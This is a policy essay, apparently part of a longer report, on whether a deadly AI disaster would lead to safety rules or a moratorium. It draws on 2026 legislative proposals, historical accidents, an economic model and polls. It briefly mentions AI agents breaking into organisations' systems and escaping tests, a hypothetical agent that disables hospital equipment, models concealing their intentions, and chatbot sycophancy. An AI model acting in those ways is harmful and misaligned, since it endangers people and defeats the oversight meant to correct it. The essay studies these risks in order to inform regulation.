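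The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

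Democrats do not agree on a moratorium either. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because it would take work away from them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which intends to investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for aviation, with permanent staff and legal powers.

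On 2 December Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech. He plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### The proposals of 30 November

Two days before that speech, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part federal law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.

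The fourth part would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to develop its successors. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, and to give researchers time to test each model before it influences the next. The fifth part would let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

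These are safety rules that include a power to ground individual models. Amodei rejects a moratorium as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. To keep ahead of China while American companies slow down, he wants Congress to tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports for this purpose. He also applauded a September agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel resembles the reporting treaty that followed Chernobyl.

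Anthropic has begun its own, shorter waiting period of 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a change it says was not a response to any incident.

OpenAI's proposal is less detailed but could go further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved.

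OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave each word that actually came next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model that gave each one a probability of one in four would score 4. Perplexity is hard to fake on text the model has never seen, but it doesn't measure what a model can do when it acts on its own, which was the problem in the summer's incidents, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

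Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first omission matters most because a limit just above today's models would soon become a moratorium on better ones until developers met the conditions, while a limit far above them would not stop any models for years.

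### Objections from both sides

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and risk reports are fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over far more sales than a small one can.

A rough calculation with invented prices shows how this could work. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, and training one with 10²⁷ would cost $560 million. If complying with the rules cost $5 million per model, it would nearly double the cost of the smaller model and add less than 1 percent to the cost of the larger.

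The objection is therefore strongest against a low threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Raising the threshold towards 10²⁷ would spare most small firms. VandeHei and Allen report the usual reply, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A company may also benefit from a rule that the public needs, as American airlines did in the 1920s.

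An established company may gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but it would gain little from a halt to its own work. If large AI developers keep asking for rules and opposing a moratorium, that may lead Congress to prefer rules, regardless of how much the economy depends on AI.

Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, mocked the 14-day wait (Häggström, 2026, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposed that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, but the real delay would be shorter because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

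In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports the five principles but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company. A developer could write a risk report that met the letter of the law but gave regulators little information. He says that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

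### Why 2026 is a weak test

These events do not yet support the claim that entrenched technologies get safety rules. Congress had passed neither rules nor a moratorium by early December, and the main federal response was a voluntary accord. The claim is also about deadly disasters, and nobody is known to have died in these incidents. Most of the harm was to organisations whose systems the agents had entered, and few members of the public would have noticed it.

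The public also learned of the incidents late and in pieces, largely when the companies chose to disclose them. The incidents therefore fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, especially the Australian case, which became public months later.

There has not been enough time for a law either. Sanders spoke about 20 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Parliament took almost seven months to require second shafts after the Hartley disaster, and Congress took 22 months to pass a chemical disclosure law after Bhopal. The lack of a government halt is slightly more informative, because some halts begin quickly. Three days after the Fukushima disaster, Angela Merkel suspended her plan to extend the lives of Germany's reactors. But she was responding to three reactor meltdowns and a powerful anti-nuclear movement, and American officials in 2026 faced nothing comparable.

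## Whether a larger AI disaster would bring rules or a moratorium

Nobody died in the AI incidents of 2026, so any forecast of how governments would respond to a deadly one has to rely on evidence from older industries, polls and argument. Most people who have written about the question expect either safety rules or a halt. A few think a disaster could lead governments to let AI developers move faster.

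### The case for rules

The argument that a larger AI disaster would bring rules rather than a moratorium has four parts. Stopping AI would be expensive because people depend on it. The firms and users who would bear the cost would oppose a halt. Investigators would find a fault to repair, or the developer would claim to have found one. Other countries would keep developing AI even if one government stopped.

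AI services already in use would probably survive a disaster because the economy depends on them. Switching them all off would cost the United States an estimated 2 percent of its output in the first quarter. Models still in training would be defended mainly by investors and lenders.

Users might resist a halt even if they dislike the industry. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50 percent thought it was good for them personally. American drivers turned against the ignition interlock in 1974, showing how strongly people can resist a rule that inconveniences them every day.

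It is less certain that investigators could find a fault to repair. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) contrast AI with spaceflight in *Will there be warning shots?* After a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and rebuilt the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which persisted for months after widely reported cases involving psychosis and suicide.

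The response would depend largely on the kind of disaster. If an agent escaped because a company had left a test system connected to the internet, the company could close the connection, and regulators could require others to do the same. If a model had concealed its intentions from its developer, perhaps nobody would know what to repair. Even then, officials under pressure could accept a repair based on a guess, as they did with the Comet airliner before its second crash in 1954. A second AI disaster after a failed repair would probably make a halt much more likely than the first did.

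Competition between countries is a stronger obstacle to halting AI than it was to halting most earlier technologies. When Germany closed its reactors, it did not expect France to gain power over it by keeping its own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China will gain an advantage. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. An official who believed even part of this would be reluctant to halt AI unless other countries did too.

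The public appears to care less about this race. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten American adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### Amodei's comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs

Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which he describes as essential to a modern economy but able to kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the most advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk were unacceptable.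 Its power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

The industries Amodei names work under very different rules. A carmaker certifies its own models, while an aircraft maker needs approval for each design. He says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an approval process that slow would in effect be a moratorium. "Regulating AI like other dangerous products" could therefore mean either rules or a halt, depending on which industry a government copies.

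Amodei also says his comparison would fail if the most powerful systems came to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", threatening humanity as a whole. Governments might then need more aggressive measures, which he does not specify and thinks it is too early to adopt. The essay does not explain how governments would know when such measures were needed. He expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. His November proposals already go further than the June essay in one respect, because they would let the government block a model's training as well as its release.

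### The case for a halt

People who expect a moratorium often cite Three Mile Island. The accident caused no measurable harm, but the stricter rules that followed helped deter new reactors for decades. They argue that politicians would be at least as harsh on an AI company whose product had killed people. Pandemics draw weaker responses because most people see them as natural and have no company to blame, whereas an AI disaster could involve a rich and unpopular company that politicians would compete to condemn. The General Motors scandal of 1966 is some evidence that corporate misconduct can move Congress to act when thousands of deaths have not.

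A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, gave a similar argument as a reason to prevent such a disaster. It cited statistical analysis that associated the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents, since American orders had already collapsed by 1979. Utilities also kept running the reactors they had, so a repeat of the nuclear pattern would mean that companies stopped developing new AI models while people kept using the existing ones.

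The argument also requires the public to learn quickly that AI caused the deaths. If equipment failed in several hospitals at once, the first reports might blame a power cut, a faulty update or a foreign government. Experts might still be arguing about the cause months later, after many people had settled on an explanation or lost interest.

Another argument for a halt is that AI differs from cars, aircraft and reactors, whose accidents always left most people alive to learn from them. An advanced AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, perhaps without a smaller accident first as a warning. Politicians could wait for a mine explosion before acting because they did not work underground, but an AI catastrophe would threaten them too, so they might treat the risk like that of a war. Governments quickly grasped the danger of nuclear weapons, and both the United States and the Soviet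 Union proposed disarmament after 1945.

But they could not agree on terms, and an arms race followed. Governments that fear a weapon will not give it up if each fears the other's weapon more. Most people also do not yet believe that AI threatens human survival. In the poll by ABC News and its partners, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

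The argument that a halt is practical is more convincing. A government that wanted to stop Americans from driving in 1966 would have faced the owners of more than 90 million vehicles. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they rely on a small number of suppliers for chips and chip-making equipment. Amodei credits American export controls on these products with much of the US lead over China. If withholding chips can slow a rival country, governments could use the same method to slow their own companies.

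That control would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. It also would not recall models people had already downloaded. And governments need a reason to stop something, even when stopping it would be easy. India and the United States could easily have banned bulk storage of methyl isocyanate after Bhopal, and neither did.

### How a disaster could speed AI up

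Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop frontier AI development, but they doubt that a disaster would achieve this. They expect any AI that causes a limited disaster to be much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, since a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. Its developers could argue that the accident had nothing to do with more powerful systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the country urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would not have been tricked.

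Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned that risky research on viruses could start one, and afterwards scientists disagreed about whether a laboratory accident had caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments, which only a few researchers carried out. By August 2025 governments had done little to restrict them worldwide, and the issue had become more partisan. Their other precedent is the American invasion of Iraq, which followed the September 11 attacks even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

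Both examples support the earlier finding that organised groups matter more than the size of the shock. They do not show that acceleration is likely. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work after the incidents of 2026. A government could also restrict the release of commercial models while paying developers to build better defences. Military competition with China would make that combination more attractive.

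### When shocks have led to treaties

A treaty could remove the objection that rivals would carry on, but past disasters have led to strong agreements only in unusual conditions. Chernobyl met most of them. Fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and both the Soviet Union and Western countries already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three Mile Island harmed no other country, and domestic rules could fix the problems it revealed. American utilities responded by setting up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance, and nuclear operators worldwide copied it after Chernobyl. Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

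COVID-19 harmed every country but led to only a weak agreement. Governments disputed the virus's origin, and rich countries competed for vaccines. Governments took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement.

The Montreal Protocol went further. A framework treaty was already in place, and producers expected to sell substitutes. The cases are few and the conditions often occurred together, so nobody can tell which conditions were essential.

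No international AI body has the expertise and membership that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. The most relevant new arrangement is the incident-reporting channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. A cross-border disaster could plausibly turn it into a reporting treaty. A joint moratorium would be much harder, because each country would want proof that the others were not still training models in secret. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

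Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries a similar incentive to join. Amodei wants the coalition to keep democracies ahead in AI, not to stop AI development, but governments could use the same trade controls to enforce a moratorium.

### Adopting a technology while learning its risks

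Most of these arguments treat the disaster as a single event and focus on what follows it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) instead modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology when it does not yet know whether a disaster is coming. The speed of adoption also affects how hard it would be to stop using the technology after a disaster.

The model divides the economy into many sectors, each using either an old technology that improves slowly or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and the harm would grow with the technology's power. After a disaster, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there will not be one.

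A sector should adopt the new technology when its extra output this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total future loss of a sector that got stuck. In the paper's example, these start at μ = 20 percent, λ = 5 percent and η = 50 percent, which gives a 0.5 percent chance each year of getting stuck. Even in the least harmful sector, L equals 50 years of output, so the expected yearly loss is 0.005 × 50, or a quarter of a year's output. At first the new technology would have to be about 25 percent better than the old one to justify the risk.

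The table shows the formula's results with their values, assuming the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and no disaster has happened yet.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should use a new technology improving 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use one improving 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
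| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

After the first two decades or so, sectors should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly than a slower-improving one, because the harm it would do in a disaster also grows faster and a short delay gives up little of its very large long-term benefit. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-improving technology and almost 60 for the faster-improving one. Firms left to themselves would adopt sooner, because they bear only part of the damage a disaster would do to everyone else.

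A tax could correct this if the government knew enough to set a different rate for each sector. A single rate would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopted the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors where a disaster would do little damage could use the technology freely and the most dangerous ones would have to wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage. Under such a policy, a government might let shops and advertisers use AI while keeping it out of power grids and hospital equipment for some years.

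Such limits would keep dependence low where a disaster would be worst, making a later halt easier. In the model, dependence grows with adoption. If half the sectors that use a technology cannot switch back, a society that has adopted it in 10 percent of sectors has 5 percent of its sectors stuck after a disaster, and one that has adopted it in 80 percent has 40 percent stuck.

The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, although early use might reveal problems sooner. Its probabilities are illustrative, and the initial 20 percent is double a survey estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Technology in the model improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model cannot be used to assess a moratorium on frontier development. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test at another company, and keeping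 AI out of hospitals would likewise not protect them from an agent that escaped elsewhere.

### What Americans told pollsters about a pause

Support for pausing AI depends heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults whether they supported or opposed a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll that also asked about a pause. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill shortly after its sponsors announced it, according to Common Dreams. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute instead asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies.

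| Poll | Date | Question or choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
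| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for |

The AI Policy Institute's two results explain most of the apparent disagreement. A ban won easily against no regulation but lost by three to one against mandatory standards. Similarly, a local ban on data centres had 57 percent support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the institute has links to advocates of AI regulation and used a panel of volunteers, but the change between questions is too large to be sampling error.

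Other polls also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, soon after the leading developers called for a slowdown. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, a larger share than supported a pause.

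Politicians have been more willing to pause new data centres than AI itself. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that several possible Democratic presidential candidates were reluctant to back a moratorium. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one.

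All these people answered before any deadly AI disaster, and a disaster could change their minds. Just Security notes that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two thirds opposed it by 1984. Safety standards would still have an advantage if Congress offered them, since voters of both parties preferred them to a ban. If Congress could not agree on standards, voters would be left with the choice in which most of them preferred a ban.

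### The same disaster in 2023, 2026 and 2031

Imagining the same disaster at different dates can show how much dependence on AI alone might change the response. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company, spreads through hospital networks and disables equipment. Two thousand people die within a week. Investigators soon identify the agent and find that the company had skipped a required check on its test system. In every version, the law, competition with China and opposition to AI are as they were at the end of 2026, and only the economy's dependence on AI differs. The 2023 version is purely a comparison, because no model available then could have done this.

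The earlier estimate for 2026 assumed that firms reorganised around AI produced 15 percent of output and would lose a tenth of it if they went without AI for three months. It also assumed that AI added 0.5 percent to the output of the whole economy. The estimate for 2023 assumes that such firms produced 1 percent of output and that AI added 0.02 percent. The estimate for 2031, after five more years of adoption, assumes that they produce 40 percent and would lose 15 percent of it, because fewer employees remember how to work without AI. It also assumes that AI adds 2 percent to the economy, roughly today's 0.5 percent plus the gain that executives expect over three years. All three estimates use an economy of $8 trillion a quarter.

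Switching off all AI services in 2031 would cause a loss of $480 billion ($8 trillion × 0.40 × 0.15), plus $160 billion for the rest of the economy. The total, $640 billion, is 8 percent of a quarter's output, about as much as the American economy shrank in the second quarter of 2020.

The 2026 estimate of the loss from a one-year moratorium on frontier development was $215 billion. The assumed losses are $25 billion for 2023, when investors had much less money in AI, and $430 billion for 2031, double the 2026 figure. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing a repeat of this disaster would be worth about $26 billion. The table divides each loss by $26 billion.

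| Date | Loss from switching off all AI services for three months | Repeat disasters this must prevent | Loss from a one-year moratorium on frontier development | Repeat disasters this must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 billion | Less than 1 | $25 billion | 1 |
| 2026 | $160 billion | 6 | $215 billion | 8 |
| 2031 | $640 billion | 25 | $430 billion | 17 |

In 2023 a government could have justified switching off every AI service if it expected this to prevent one repeat of the disaster. By 2031 it would need to prevent 25 repeats within three months, so it would almost certainly suspend the company's model and require better checks from other companies instead. Suspending one model would still do little damage only if users could move to a rival, as they could in 2026. By 2031 a moratorium on frontier development would do less damage in a year than switching off AI services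 would do in three months.

A halt would have been unlikely in 2023 even if it had cost little. American airliners carried few passengers in 1935, yet they got safety rules rather than a ban, and the skipped check in this example gives officials an obvious fault to correct. Opposition would probably change as adoption spread. More firms would need AI, but more workers would also blame it for losing their jobs. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

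The calculation can favor a moratorium if officials take the risk of extinction seriously. Suppose they believed that another year of frontier development carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. The expected loss would be 340,000 lives, worth about $4.4 trillion at the same value per life. That is ten times the assumed cost of a one-year moratorium in 2031, so even a government deeply dependent on AI would have reason to stop the training of more capable models, though it could leave existing ones running.
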